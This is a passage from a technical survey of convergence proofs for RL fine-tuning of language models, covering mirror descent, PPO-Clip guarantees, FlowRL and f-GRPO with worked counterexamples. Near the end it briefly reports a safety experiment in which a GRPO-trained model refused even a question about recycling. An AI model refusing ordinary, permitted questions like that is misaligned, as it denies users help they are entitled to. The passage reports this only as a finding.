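A theorem that tolerated a few violations would be more practical, and an appendix to the paper offers one. Let L_m be the surrogate gain on accepted responses, B a bound on its error, r the rejection rate and D the total variation between the two policies' whole responses. Then

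J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L_m − B − r − D,

so J improves whenever L_m exceeds B + r + D. The inequality is correct, but L_m can never be that large. It differs by at most B from the true change in the reward earned on accepted responses, and for rewards between 0 and 1 that change is at most D. L_m is therefore at most B + D, and the test fails for every update.

The experiments support masking better than the theorem does. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems with GRPO, using different programs for generation and training to create a realistic mismatch. They tracked the gap between the average log-probabilities that the two programs assigned to the same responses. PPO clipping led to a larger gap and worse scores than plain token-level importance weighting. Masking with a threshold of 0.05 on the maximum KL, or 0.001 on the average KL, kept the gap bounded while scores on the 2025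 AIME, a mathematics competition, continued to rise. Doubling either threshold led to failure, but the two doubled thresholds worked when combined.

A threshold of 0.05 is about 17,000 times the value at which the Pinsker-Marginal bound equals 1 for 4,096 tokens. Even with each total variation capped at its maximum of 1, the bound at this threshold is about 2,600. The improvement theorem therefore cannot explain why these runs were stable. Li and colleagues' other explanation is more plausible: responses with extreme ratios contribute most of the gradient noise, and masking removes them.

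## Proofs of convergence to an optimal policy in standard reinforcement learning

A policy can improve monotonically and still stall far from the optimum. Proofs of global convergence therefore compare each policy with an optimal one, π*, and use the distance between them to bound the remaining gap in reward. Many of these proofs measure that distance with KL divergence and apply to policy mirror descent, which repeatedly maximises reward minus a penalty for diverging from the previous policy.

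The strongest results are for decision problems with finitely many states and actions and a tabular policy, which stores a separate probability for every action in every state. For a language model, a state is a context and an action is the next token.

### Mirror descent on a table of probabilities

In every state s, mirror descent with step size η chooses the action probabilities that maximise

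E[Aₜ(s, a)] − (1/η) KL(π(·|s)‖πₜ(·|s)), with a from π(·|s).

The solution has a closed form:

πₜ₊₁(a|s) = πₜ(a|s) exp(ηAₜ(s, a)) / Zₜ(s).

Each action's probability grows or shrinks exponentially with its advantage, and Zₜ(s) rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

The natural policy gradient leads to the same formula. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. The ordinary gradient for an action is proportional to the action's probability and to how often the policy visits the state, so it is almost zero for a good action that the policy rarely takes. Multiplying by the inverse Fisher matrix cancels both factors. In the earlier example with two responses and one parameter θ, the slope of J and the Fisher information are both p(1 − p), so a natural gradient step adds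 η to θ. Starting from p = 0.001 with η = 1, the natural gradient reaches J = 0.99 in 12 steps, while ordinary gradient ascent takes about 1,100.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that this update reaches the optimum at rate 1/T, where T is now the number of updates. They assume exact advantages, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount γ. Their proof has five steps:

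1. Apply the performance difference identity to π*. The shortfall V* − Vₜ equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of π*'s actions in the states that π* visits.
2. Take logarithms of the update, which gives ηAₜ = log(πₜ₊₁/πₜ) + log Zₜ. Averaged over π*'s actions, the right side is KL(π*‖πₜ) − KL(π*‖πₜ₊₁) + log Zₜ.
3. Add up all T updates. The KL terms cancel except for the first and last, so together they contribute at most KL(π*‖π₀). If the first policy is uniform over |𝒜| actions, this is at most log|𝒜|.
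4. The average of log Zₜ is at most η times the improvement that the update brings when an episode starts in one of π*'s states. These improvements cannot add up to more than 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible value.
5. No update lowers the value, so the last policy is at least as good as the average one.

The result is

V* − V_T ≤ log|𝒜| / ((1 − γ)ηT) + 1 / ((1 − γ)²T).

With η of at least (1 − γ)log|𝒜|, the policy comes within ε of the optimum after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, however many states there are.

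Step 5 relies on monotonic improvement but, unlike the TRPO bound, has no penalty for large steps. The update gives the new policy a non-negative expected advantage in every state, so the improvement guarantee holds whichever states the new policy visits. A trust region is needed only when an update improves some contexts at the expense of others, as happens when contexts share weights or when the advantages are estimates.

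Ordinary gradient methods have much weaker guarantees. Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent on the probabilities themselves needs at most 64γ|𝒮||𝒜|D²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²) updates, where |𝒮| is the number of states and D is the distribution mismatch, the largest ratio between how often π* visits a state and how often training starts there. With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and D at its minimum of 1, the bound is 2.5 × 10¹⁶ updates, compared with 20,000 for the natural gradient. For gradient ascent on softmax parameters, they prove convergence to the optimum but give no rate.

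They also show that some dependence on D is unavoidable for methods based on finding a small gradient. Their example is a chain of H + 2 states in which only one of four actions leads towards the reward. If the policy chooses that action with probability below ¼ in every state, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). For H = 1,000 that is below 10⁻¹¹⁹, yet the policy's value is about 125 below the optimum, where no policy's value can exceed 1,001.

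### What the rate means for whole responses

A language model has far too many contexts for a table, since ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 already allow 10⁵⁰ sequences. The theorem is still instructive if we treat a whole response as one action, because we can then set γ to 0 and the bound becomes KL(π*‖π₀)/(ηT) + 1/T.

The KL is about 47,000 if training starts from a uniform distribution over responses of 4,096 tokens, but 4.6 if it starts from a base model that produces an optimal response with probability 0.01 on every prompt. In the second case, with η = 1, the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 after 57 updates. If rewards are 0 or 1, the exact formula gives 7 updates.

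That formula also connects mirror descent with the divergence-matching view. Since the advantages of whole responses differ only by their rewards, T updates multiply the initial probability of each response by exp(ηT r(x, y)) and rescale. The resulting policy is therefore the target distribution q from the earlier derivation, with π₀ as the reference and β = 1/(ηT). In the earlier three-token example, one update with η = 2 produces the target for β = 0.5, and five updates produce the target for β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues build their analysis of pretrained models on an approximate version of this update.

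### Growing steps and regularised objectives

The 1/T rate describes the shortfall on the worst problem for a given T. Suppose that two responses start with equal probability and earn rewards of 1 and 1 − Δ. Once the step sizes add up to S, the shortfall is Δ/(1 + e^(ΔS)). For S = 100, it is 0.000005 if Δ = 0.1, 0.0027 if Δ = 0.01 and 0.0005 if Δ = 0.001. The shortfall is at most 0.28/S for any Δ. With a constant step size, S grows linearly, which produces the 1/T rate. If the step size doubles at each update, S roughly doubles and the worst-case shortfall roughly halves.

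Xiao (2022), Lan (2023) and Johnson and colleagues (2023) studied such schedules for problems with many steps. The argument is short. Let Q be the expected return after taking a given action and then following the current policy, and let g be the action with the highest Q. The new policy maximises the penalised objective, so it does at least as well there as a policy that always takes g. Its average Q is therefore at most −log πₜ(g|s)/η below the maximum. It follows that

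largest new shortfall ≤ γ × largest old shortfall + largest value of −log πₜ(g|s)/η.

If the step size grows fast enough for the last term to shrink geometrically, the shortfall also shrinks geometrically. A schedule fixed in advance may not be enough, because earlier large steps can make g very improbable. The step size may have to depend on the current policy.

This argument does not prove convergence when γ = 1, the usual choice for language models. As the step size goes to infinity, however, the update becomes policy iteration, which switches in every state to the action with the highest value under the current policy. For responses of at most 4,096 tokens, policy iteration needs at most 4,096 rounds, because it optimises the choice of the last token first and then works backwards.

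Increasing step sizes also require accurate advantage estimates. The update exponentiates the estimated advantage multiplied by the step size η, so at η = 100 an error of 0.1 changes a probability ratio by a factor of about 22,000. When advantages are estimated from samples, the known proofs use constant or decreasing step sizes instead.

Regularising the objective also speeds up convergence. If the objective is J minus τ times the KL divergence from a fixed reference, and we again treat the whole response as one action, each update multiplies the gap between the log-probabilities of the policy and those of the target q by 1 − ητ, apart from an additive constant that normalisation removes. The gap shrinks geometrically, and a single update closes it when ητ = 1.

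*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) proves the corresponding theorem for problems with many steps. The method adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many actions. With exact values, it converges geometrically for a wide range of learning rates, and even faster near the optimum. It also remains stable when the values are inexact.

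But these proofs show convergence to the optimum of the regularised problem. If the KL penalty has weight τ and the base model produces an optimal response with probability p, the expected reward at that optimum can be up to τ log(1/p) below the maximum. For p = 0.01, τ must be at most about 0.002 to guarantee a loss below 0.01.

In *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Neu, Jonsson and Gómez (2017) showed that an exact version of TRPO is a form of mirror descent and converges to the optimal policy, though they gave no convergence rate. They also showed that a common way of adding an entropy bonus to the policy gradient may never converge to a fixed policy.

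### Trust regions with samples

TRPO's original justification was an improvement theorem that its practical version did not satisfy. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Adaptive Trust Region Policy Optimization*, justify the practical version directly. The penalty they study weights the KL in each state by how often the current policy visits that state, as averaging the KL over sampled states does. The first-order estimate of the change in value has the same weights, so they cancel and the problem splits into a separate mirror-descent update for each state.

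With exact values, step sizes proportional to 1/√(k + 1) at update k give a shortfall of order 1/√N after N updates. If the objective has a regulariser of strength λ, step sizes of 1/(λ(k + 2)) give a rate of 1/N. The paper's unregularised rate is slower than the 1/N rate of Agarwal and colleagues, but its proof extends to sampled data without requiring that updates improve the policy. The paper concludes that guaranteed improvement may be unnecessary. In its comparison, the sample requirement grows with (1 − γ)⁻⁵ for Kakade and Langford's cautious mixing method and with only (1 − γ)⁻³ for the unregularised method. At γ = 0.99, these terms differ by a factor of 10,000.

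The sampled theorem differs from language-model training. Its algorithm picks a visited state, takes a uniformly random action there and follows the current policy to estimate the return. Engineers do not insert uniformly random tokens into responses, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 most of them would be nonsense. The number of samples per update also grows with the number of states and the square of the number of actions, which is ten billion for a vocabulary of that size. Finally, the theorem concerns the best policy found so far, which may not be the last one.

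For a fixed λ, regularisation reduces the required number of samples from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/(λε³). To come within ε of the unregularised optimum, however, the general way to control the regulariser's effect is to make λ proportional to ε, which brings the number of samples back to order 1/ε⁴.

Shani and colleagues describe two differences between their exact algorithm and TRPO as minor. Theirs uses a penalty instead of a constraint, and it reverses the order of the two policies in the KL. The reversal matters for the proof because the closed-form update and the cancellation of KL terms both require the new policy to come first. In practice, the reversal is harmless if the steps are small.

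The method also works with squared Euclidean distance, which, like KL, is a Bregman divergence. A Bregman divergence is the gap at one point between a convex function and its tangent drawn at another point. For distributions over three or more outcomes, KL is the only divergence, up to a constant factor, that is both a Bregman divergence and an f-divergence. Mirror-descent theorems for "general divergences" therefore do not cover updates with chi-squared, Hellinger or total variation penalties, which are all f-divergences.

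### How approximation error can swamp the rate

Once a network or a linear model replaces the table, it can no longer represent every advantage. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, Agarwal and colleagues bound the shortfall of the best policy so far by three terms. The first falls as 1/√T and the second comes from having finitely many samples. The third is

√(M · 4|𝒜| · ε_approx / (1 − γ)³),

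where ε_approx is the mean squared error of the best available fit to Q on the training distribution. M is the largest ratio between a test distribution and the training distribution. The test distribution takes the states that the optimal policy visits and picks actions uniformly.

A small example shows the effect this term can have. A prompt has two possible responses. The common one has a reward of 0.5 and makes up 99.99% of the training data, and the rare one has a reward of 1 and makes up 0.01%. The model has a single feature, equal to 1 for the common response and 0 for the rare one. It predicts a response's value as a weight w times the feature, and the log-odds of the common response are a parameter θ times the feature.

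The best fit is w = 0.5. It fits the common response exactly and predicts 0 for the rare one, so the mean squared error is 0.0001. Each update then adds 0.5η to θ, so the policy keeps moving towards the common response and its shortfall approaches 0.5, even though the policy class contains policies arbitrarily close to optimal.

In the bound, M is 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000, and with γ = 0 the third term is √(5,000 × 8 × 0.0001) = 2. The first term is about 0.06 after 100 updates and 0.006 after 10,000, but the third stays at 2. With the same M, the third term would fall to 0.01 only if the mean squared error were 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

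If the training data came from the current policy instead, the mean squared error would fall as the rare response disappeared, so monitoring the average error would suggest steady progress. The example uses a variant of the natural gradient that fits Q. Fitting advantages with centred features would solve this case, but in general a good average fit is weak evidence of a good fit on actions that are rare in the data.

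*Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) gives a convergence rate of 1/T, or a geometric rate under further conditions on the features, both up to an approximation error. Alfano and colleagues (2023) extended geometric rates to general policy classes and Bregman divergences, again up to an approximation error. With a faster rate, training reaches this error level sooner but does not lower it.

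Very wide networks avoid part of the problem because their weights need to move so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear model with very many features. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) used this in *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* to prove global convergence for a version of PPO with an adaptive KL penalty. According to Shani and colleagues, the number of samples required grows as 1/ε⁸, compared with 1/ε⁴ for a table. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.1 requires 100 million samples instead of 10,000.

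### Proofs for PPO with clipping

*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023) contains what it describes as the first global convergence guarantee for a variant of PPO with clipping. It starts from the observation that PPO's clipped objective is a hinge loss, a standard loss for training classifiers. Apart from terms that do not depend on the policy, the objective for one token is

−|A| · max(0, ε − sign(A)(ρ − 1)).

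The sign of the advantage acts as the label and its size as the weight.

Unlike the usual algorithm, the one in the proof runs an inner loop of mirror descent to obtain improved action probabilities and then fits a policy network to them by regression, while another network estimates Q. The remaining error depends on the width of the networks and the number of inner iterations. *Non-Asymptotic Global Convergence of PPO-Clip* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) also proves global convergence, for a setting in which probabilities stay away from zero. Neither proof covers a transformer trained with a few clipped gradient steps on each batch.

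Proofs for versions closer to the usual algorithm give weaker guarantees. Jin, Li and Wang (2024), in *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip*, keep the clipping and the repeated updates and prove convergence to a stationary point, up to the bias of the advantage estimates. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, also cover reusing a batch in randomly shuffled order. They treat PPO as gradient ascent with increasingly biased steps rather than as a trust-region method. The first step after each round of generation follows the true gradient, and the bias of each later step is at most a constant R times the distance the parameters have moved since generation.

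For exact gradients, C rounds of generation and K steps per round, they prove that the smallest squared gradient during the run is at most

2Δ₀/(ηCK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G²/6.

Δ₀ is the initial shortfall and G bounds the size of each step's gradient. Reusing a batch lowers the first term and raises the second, so when the learning rate is very small, extra steps help without requiring new responses. With the best K, the bound falls as C^(−2/3).

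With sampled gradients, two terms remain in the bound on the squared gradient however long training lasts. One is sampling noise, which falls with the amount of data per round. The other is 12T²Π²δ², where T is the episode length, Π is an upper limit on the size of the gradient of a log-probability, and δ is the bias of the advantage estimates. The squared gradient cannot exceed T²Π² times the square of the largest advantage, so the bound is informative only if δ is less than 29% of the largest advantage. Döring and colleagues call the constants "huge" and present the theorem as structural insight. Their clipping differs from PPO's in that it drops the gradient on both sides of the interval, whatever the sign of the advantage.

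In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) dropped the assumption that the value estimates are good. PPO's critic, the network that estimates values, has to track a target that changes with the policy, and the critic's errors in turn distort the policy's updates. Su and colleagues prove bounds for the critic and the policy together. The policy's learning rate has to be small compared with the critic's, unless the method estimates advantages from complete returns.

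One explicit schedule for a run of T updates sets the policy's learning rate proportional to T^(−3/5), the critic's learning rate and the limit on KL to T^(−2/5), and the batch size to T^(2/5). The average squared gradient then falls as T^(−2/5), so halving it takes 5.7 times as many updates and 11 times as many responses. These settings depend on the planned length of the run but stay constant during it.

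For a fixed KL limit κ per token, responses of H tokens and a clipping range of 0.2, the bound includes an error of at least 32κ((1 + √H)² + 36) times the largest possible squared gradient. At H = 4,096, the bound is uninformative unless κ is below 0.000007. The basic theorem also requires a finite set of possible responses and is uninformative unless the batch contains at least 16 times as many responses as that set. A second version counts combinations of context and token instead, but Su and colleagues note that the number of contexts can grow exponentially with length. They state that their guarantees "do not cover unrestricted neural PPO".

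Both bounds become worse as the clipping range narrows. In each proof, convergence comes from ordinary gradient ascent, and clipping adds bias that the other assumptions have to keep small. The proofs therefore do not show that clipping stabilises training.

| Proof | Update | Policy class | Gradients or values | Step-size rule | Guarantee | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | natural gradient | table | exact | constant, any size | optimum, 1/T | none |
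| Johnson and colleagues | mirror descent | table | exact | growing, adapted to the policy | optimum, geometric | none |
| *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* | natural gradient with entropy bonus | table | exact | wide range | regularised optimum, geometric | none |
| Shani and colleagues | KL mirror descent | table | sampled | proportional to 1/√(k + 1) | optimum, 1/√N, best policy so far | sampling error × mismatch |
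| Shani and colleagues | the same, regularised | table | sampled | 1/(λ(k + 2)) | regularised optimum, 1/N, best policy so far | sampling error × mismatch |
| Agarwal and colleagues | natural gradient with fitted Q | log-linear | sampled | constant, proportional to 1/√T | optimum, 1/√T, best policy so far | sampling error, approximation error × mismatch |
| *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* | clipped mirror descent, then regression | neural network | learned Q | inner loop for each update | optimum | falls with width and inner iterations |
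| Döring and colleagues | clipped gradient, reshuffled data | smooth, bounded log-probability gradients | sampled | constant, below a smoothness limit | small gradient at some point | sampling noise, advantage bias |
| Su and colleagues | PPO-Clip with critic | smooth, all probabilities above a minimum | sampled | constant, proportional to T^(−3/5) | small average gradient | batch reuse, drift, clipping |

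### A theorem that names language-model training

Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *A Universal Banach-Bregman Framework for Stochastic Iterations*, state a convergence theorem for reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty. According to the theorem, the policy converges to the minimum of the penalised loss under mirror-prox, an algorithm that takes a trial step, recomputes the gradient there and uses it for the actual step. The framework is set in Banach spaces, which are vector spaces with a notion of length but not necessarily of angle. It covers many algorithms by showing that the Bregman divergence from the solution to the current iterate falls on average, apart from errors with a finite sum.

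The framework covers mirror-prox when the gradient approximates a monotone operator. An operator F is monotone if (F(u) − F(v)) · (u − v) is never negative. When F is the gradient of a loss, F is monotone exactly when the loss is convex. Whether language-model training meets this condition depends on what the variables are.

The loss −J + β KL(π‖π_ref) is convex if the variables are the probabilities of complete responses, because the expected reward J is linear in those probabilities and the KL penalty is convex. The theorem is stated for this case, with the policy as a point in the set of probability distributions.

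The convexity condition fails if the variables are the weights of a transformer. Expected reward lies between 0 and 1, and the KL from the reference has a finite maximum because the reference gives every response of limited length a positive probability. The loss is therefore bounded for all possible weights. A convex function on an unlimited space can be bounded only if it is constant, and if the loss were constant, training would have no effect.

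In the two-response example, with a reference that gives each response a probability of 0.5, the gradient of the loss is p(1 − p)(βθ − 1). For β = 0.1, it falls from −0.126 at θ = −2 to −0.250 at θ = 0, so it is not a monotone operator. A stronger penalty does not help, because for every β the gradient becomes positive once θ exceeds 1/β and then falls back towards zero as θ grows.

The theorem also assumes that the expected squared size of the sampled gradient tends to zero. For a convex loss on an unconstrained space, a vanishing gradient is most of what a convergence proof has to establish, so someone applying the theorem would need a separate argument that training achieves it.

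The language-model experiment does not test the theorem either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned distilgpt2, a small language model, to predict the next token of Wikipedia text, with no reward or reference policy. They tested over-relaxation, which lengthens each step by a factor λ. With plain stochastic gradient descent, λ = 1.8 lowered the final loss from 1.160 to 0.882, but for that optimiser this is the same as raising the learning rate by 80%. With RMSProp, which scales its own steps, the same setting raised the loss from 0.032 to 0.036.

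## Proofs for objectives that fit the policy to a target distribution

A divergence-matching loss is smallest when the policy equals the target, and this usually takes only a line or two to prove. For methods that set a new target each round, a theorem may also show that solving each round exactly raises expected reward. Neither result shows that gradient steps reach the minimiser when the policy is a network whose weights are shared by all responses. The proofs for the methods below are mostly of these two kinds, and whether the gradient steps succeed is either assumed or left to experiment.

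### Distributional policy gradients

The simplest target for problems with a checking program is the base model with every wrong answer removed:

q(y|x) = π_base(y|x) v(x, y) / Z(x),

where v is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The normalising constant Z(x) is the probability that the base model answers correctly. Of all policies that are always right, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, as Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, point out.

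Distributional policy gradients, which date from 2019 and which Khalifa and colleagues applied to language models in 2021, minimise KL(q‖π), the forward KL. Sampling from q directly would be slow on hard prompts, so the current policy generates the responses and the algorithm reweights them:

∇KL(q‖π) = −E_π[(q(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1) ∇ log π(y|x)].

A wrong answer gets a weight of −1. A correct answer gets a positive weight while the policy produces it less often than the target does, and a negative weight once the policy produces it more often. REINFORCE keeps favouring a correct answer however common it has become.

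In 2023 Go and colleagues extended the method to any f-divergence D_f(π‖q), replacing the reward with −f′(π/q). With the reverse KL, KL(π‖q), and the reweighted target, the method becomes ordinary KL-penalised reinforcement learning. In each case the gradient formula is exact and q minimises the divergence.

Forward KL allows a stronger result when the policy is a table of probabilities. In the earlier example with two responses and one parameter θ, suppose the target gives the good response a probability of 1. The slope of the forward KL is then p − 1, and the loss is convex in θ, so gradient descent with exact gradients approaches the minimum. At p = 0.001 the slope is −0.999, while the slope of expected reward is only 0.001. But when the policy generates the data, learning at this p is still difficult because the gradient estimates are noisy. 94% of batches of 64 responses contain no good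 response, and those batches barely move θ. The loss is also no longer convex when a transformer replaces the table.

The algorithm also needs Z(x), which engineers can estimate once from the base model's success rate because q is fixed. The estimate requires many thousands of samples for a prompt that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts.

### Trajectory balance and FlowRL

Another way to fit a target is to regress log-probabilities on it. Let q̃ be the target before normalisation. The trajectory-balance loss for one response is

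(log Z(x) + log π(y|x) − log q̃(y|x))².

The trajectory balance loss comes from generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward. If the loss is zero for every response, then π = q̃/Z, and Z must be the correct normalising constant because π sums to 1. This holds whichever policy generated the responses, as long as every response had some chance of appearing. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) connects the loss to an older algorithm for KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

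*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2025) applies this loss to reasoning problems. Its target is π_ref exp(βr), so its setting of β = 15 corresponds to a KL penalty of strength 1/15. A small three-layer network learns to predict log Z from the prompt.

They prove that minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL "in terms of expected gradients". If the current policy generates the responses, the average gradient is

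2E_π[(log π − log q̃ + log Z) ∇ log π].

The log Z term averages to zero, as any baseline does, leaving twice the gradient of KL(π‖q). Under these conditions, the value of Z affects only the noise. If an older policy generated the responses, the term no longer averages to zero, and an error in the predicted log Z biases the average update.

The loss that they actually train with differs from the one in the proof. To prevent exploding gradients on responses of up to 8,000 tokens, they divide both log-probabilities by the response length |y|. Setting this new loss to zero gives

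π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(|y|(βr − log Z)),

which is a different target. Suppose that the reference policy gives two correct answers a probability of 0.25 each, and that one has 1,000 tokens and the other 2,000. The original target splits the probability equally between them, apart from a negligible share for wrong answers. The new one gives the longer answer 0.61 and the shorter one 0.39. Precision also becomes a problem, because an error of 0.001 in log Z changes the implied probability of a response with 1,000 tokens by a factor of 2.7.

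They also standardise rewards within each group of responses, as GRPO does. The gap between a right and a wrong answer is then 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the current success rate, so the target moves as the policy improves, even with fixed hyperparameters. Finally, they weight each response by a clipped importance ratio. These weights are positive, so they do not change which policy has zero loss, but they do affect how the remaining error is spread across responses if the network cannot reach zero.

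On six sets of maths problems, FlowRL averaged 35.6 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 32.5 for GRPO and 32.0 for PPO. With the 32B model it averaged 48.4, against 38.3 for GRPO and 43.3 for PPO. A language model that rated the variety of solutions gave FlowRL nearly double the score of the best alternative. The large gap at 32B may partly reflect a weak baseline, since GRPO training lowered the model's score on one set of problems from 27.0 to 19.0. Without importance weights, FlowRL's average at 7B fell to 26.7, below both GRPO and PPO, so its advantage does not come from the target distribution alone.

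### Distribution matching for diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start from a masked response and fill in the tokens in any order. Computing the exact probability of a whole response takes a lot of computation, so importance ratios are hard to obtain. In *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore train with forward KL, where the network's own log-probability appears only as the quantity to increase.

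The target is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/α). A frozen copy of the policy, refreshed periodically, generates the responses. Each response receives a weight proportional to exp(r/α) times the ratio of the reference policy's probability to the frozen copy's, with both probabilities computed for the same order of filling in tokens. A softmax makes the weights in each group sum to 1, which is equivalent to estimating the normalising constant Z from that group. The loss is the weighted average of an upper bound on −log π. Calculating this bound from randomly masked copies of the response takes little compute.

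The target minimises the exact forward KL, but with a finite group, dividing by this estimate biases the weights. If all four responses in a group are wrong and the frozen copy still equals the reference policy, each weight is ¼ and the update makes the four wrong answers more likely. Zhu, Guo and colleagues note that forward KL can fail with small batches, and they subtract a baseline from the weights, much like the −1 in the distributional policy gradient. Accuracy was up to 39.6 percentage points higher than with earlier reinforcement-learning methods for such models, which is strong evidence for the full method but does not isolate the effect of the target.

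### Replacing the normalising constant with the mean reward

Policy mirror descent can also work by regression. In round t the target is the previous policy reweighted by reward, so the new policy should satisfy

log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) = r(x, y)/τ − log Z_t(x), with Z_t(x) = E[exp(r/τ)] under π_t.

The Kimi developers replaced log Z_t with the mean reward divided by τ when training K1.5 and K2. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the objective that this substitution optimises.

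The mean reward divided by τ is never larger than log Z_t, so the regression targets are too high and the probabilities that they imply add up to more than 1. No policy can fit them all. Let Δ be a response's reward minus the mean. The best compromise is

π_{t+1} = π_t exp(Δ/τ − W((λ/τ²) exp(Δ/τ))),

where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w ↦ we^w, and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The same policy maximises

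E_π[r] − τ KL(π‖π_t) − (λ/2τ) χ²(π‖π_t).

The shortcut thus adds a chi-squared penalty that nobody wrote into the loss. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate p, λ/τ approaches p(1 − p) as τ shrinks, so the extra penalty remains even when the KL penalty has almost vanished. Solving both problems exactly for τ = 0.1 shows how much more cautious the update becomes:

| Success rate before the round | After, with the exact constant | After, with the mean reward |
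|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 0.9996 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.99995 | 0.997 |

The exact constant, log Z, looks far better here, but engineers have to estimate it. With 16 responses to a prompt whose success rate is 0.01, 85% of groups contain no correct response. The estimate of log Z is then 0, and the regression leaves the probabilities of wrong answers unchanged. If one response is correct, estimating Z for each wrong answer from the other 15 responses gives a target log-ratio of −7.3, although the true value is −5.4. Using the mean reward instead gives targets of 0 and −0.67 in the same two cases. This shortcut targets a smaller improvement in the policy, but its target varies much less with which responses are sampled.

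Xu and colleagues then bound the reward after a single round. If the exact solution shrinks the shortfall 1 − J by a factor 1 − η, the fitted policy satisfies

1 − J(π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η)(1 − J(π_t)) + error.

The error grows with the inaccuracy of the estimated targets and falls with the number of samples. It is multiplied by a factor that, for small τ, is at least about 1/√p, where p is the success rate, so the factor is at least about 10 when p is 0.01. The policy improves only if the gain from the first term exceeds the error. The theorem assumes that a finite policy class contains the exact solution, that log-ratios are bounded and that the optimiser comes within ε_opt of the best fit to the sample. It does not prove that gradient steps meet this last condition.

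The experiments used each batch for 16 successive updates. With Qwen2.5-7B, the mean-reward version averaged 17.6 to 19.6 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, depending on τ, compared with 13.8 for GRPO. Plain policy gradient with fresh responses reached 18.5 but took about 4.5 times as long per token. Estimating the exact constant made training highly unstable, even with a much larger τ, as the analysis of small groups predicts.

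### What the f-GRPO theorem establishes

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, build a new pair of distributions in every round. Let m be the previous policy's average reward on a prompt. D⁺ contains only responses with rewards above m, each weighted by (r − m)e^r, and D⁻ contains only those below m, weighted by (m − r)e^(−r). With s = β log(π/π_ref), the loss is, up to scaling,

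−E[g(s)] over D⁺ + E[f*(g(s))] over D⁻.

Here g is an increasing function, called the link, and f* is the convex conjugate of f, f*(u) = max over t of (ut − f(t)). If s could be any function, the minimum of this loss would be minus the f-divergence between D⁺ and D⁻. The previous policy generates G responses per prompt, and a softmax of ±r − log π_t estimates each response's weight in D⁺ or D⁻.

Theorem 4.3 makes the demanding assumptions that the group size G tends to infinity and that every round ends at the exact minimiser. Under these assumptions, expected reward is higher than the reference policy's after every round. If the link also satisfies a condition on its behaviour at large ratios, as all six links in the paper do, expected reward rises strictly from round to round until it is the highest available on each prompt.

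The theorem assumes that each round is solved exactly, and it does not show that gradient steps achieve this. When rewards are 0 or 1, the result follows almost entirely from that assumption, because the first exact round removes every wrong answer and brings J to its maximum of 1.

For f-GRPO, the claim that the loss estimates a divergence is not very informative. D⁺ and D⁻ never overlap, so the divergence between them is a constant that depends only on f (infinite for KL) and cannot measure progress.

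The theorem's formula for the new policy also needs a correction. Haldar and colleagues find the best unrestricted s, which is infinite on above-average responses, and normalise afterwards. This gives the reference policy with the below-average responses removed. But the minimisation should include only policies whose probabilities sum to 1, and this constraint changes the minimiser. Suppose the reference policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong one 0.2. The formula gives the correct answers 0.75 and 0.25, and the KL version of the loss is then −0.22β. Giving each correct answer 0.5 lowers the loss to −0.37β. For KL, the true minimiser is D⁺, which is uniform over all correct responses when rewards are 0 and 1. The conclusion about reward still holds, because both policies give probability only to above-average responses.

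A uniform distribution over every string the checker accepts would put most of its probability on strange text with the right final answer. Finite groups of responses also cannot approximate it closely. If the log-probabilities of two correct responses differ by 10, a small difference for long texts, the softmax gives the less probable one about 22,000 times as much weight.

For GRPO without clipping, Haldar and colleagues prove only that exact rounds keep reward above the reference policy's, but reward can still fall from one round to the next. For example, if the reference policy's success rate is 0.01 and the penalty is very strong (β = 2), the success rate rises to 0.61 after one exact round and falls to 0.03 after the next. At the usual β of a few hundredths, the first exact round brings the success rate close to 1.

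The six versions of f-GRPO scored 61.2 to 61.9 on the MATH500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, against 60.6 for GRPO, but GRPO beat several of them on some other problem sets. A companion loss, f-HAL, adds pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its theorem also requires that better responses never receive lower rewards, and it guarantees improvement only over the reference policy. In a safety experiment with a learned reward model, the model trained with GRPO refused even a question about recycling, whereas the one trained with f-HAL stayed helpful. No theorem about reward could have revealed this problem, because higher reward was the wrong goal in that experiment.

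The table summarises the six methods.

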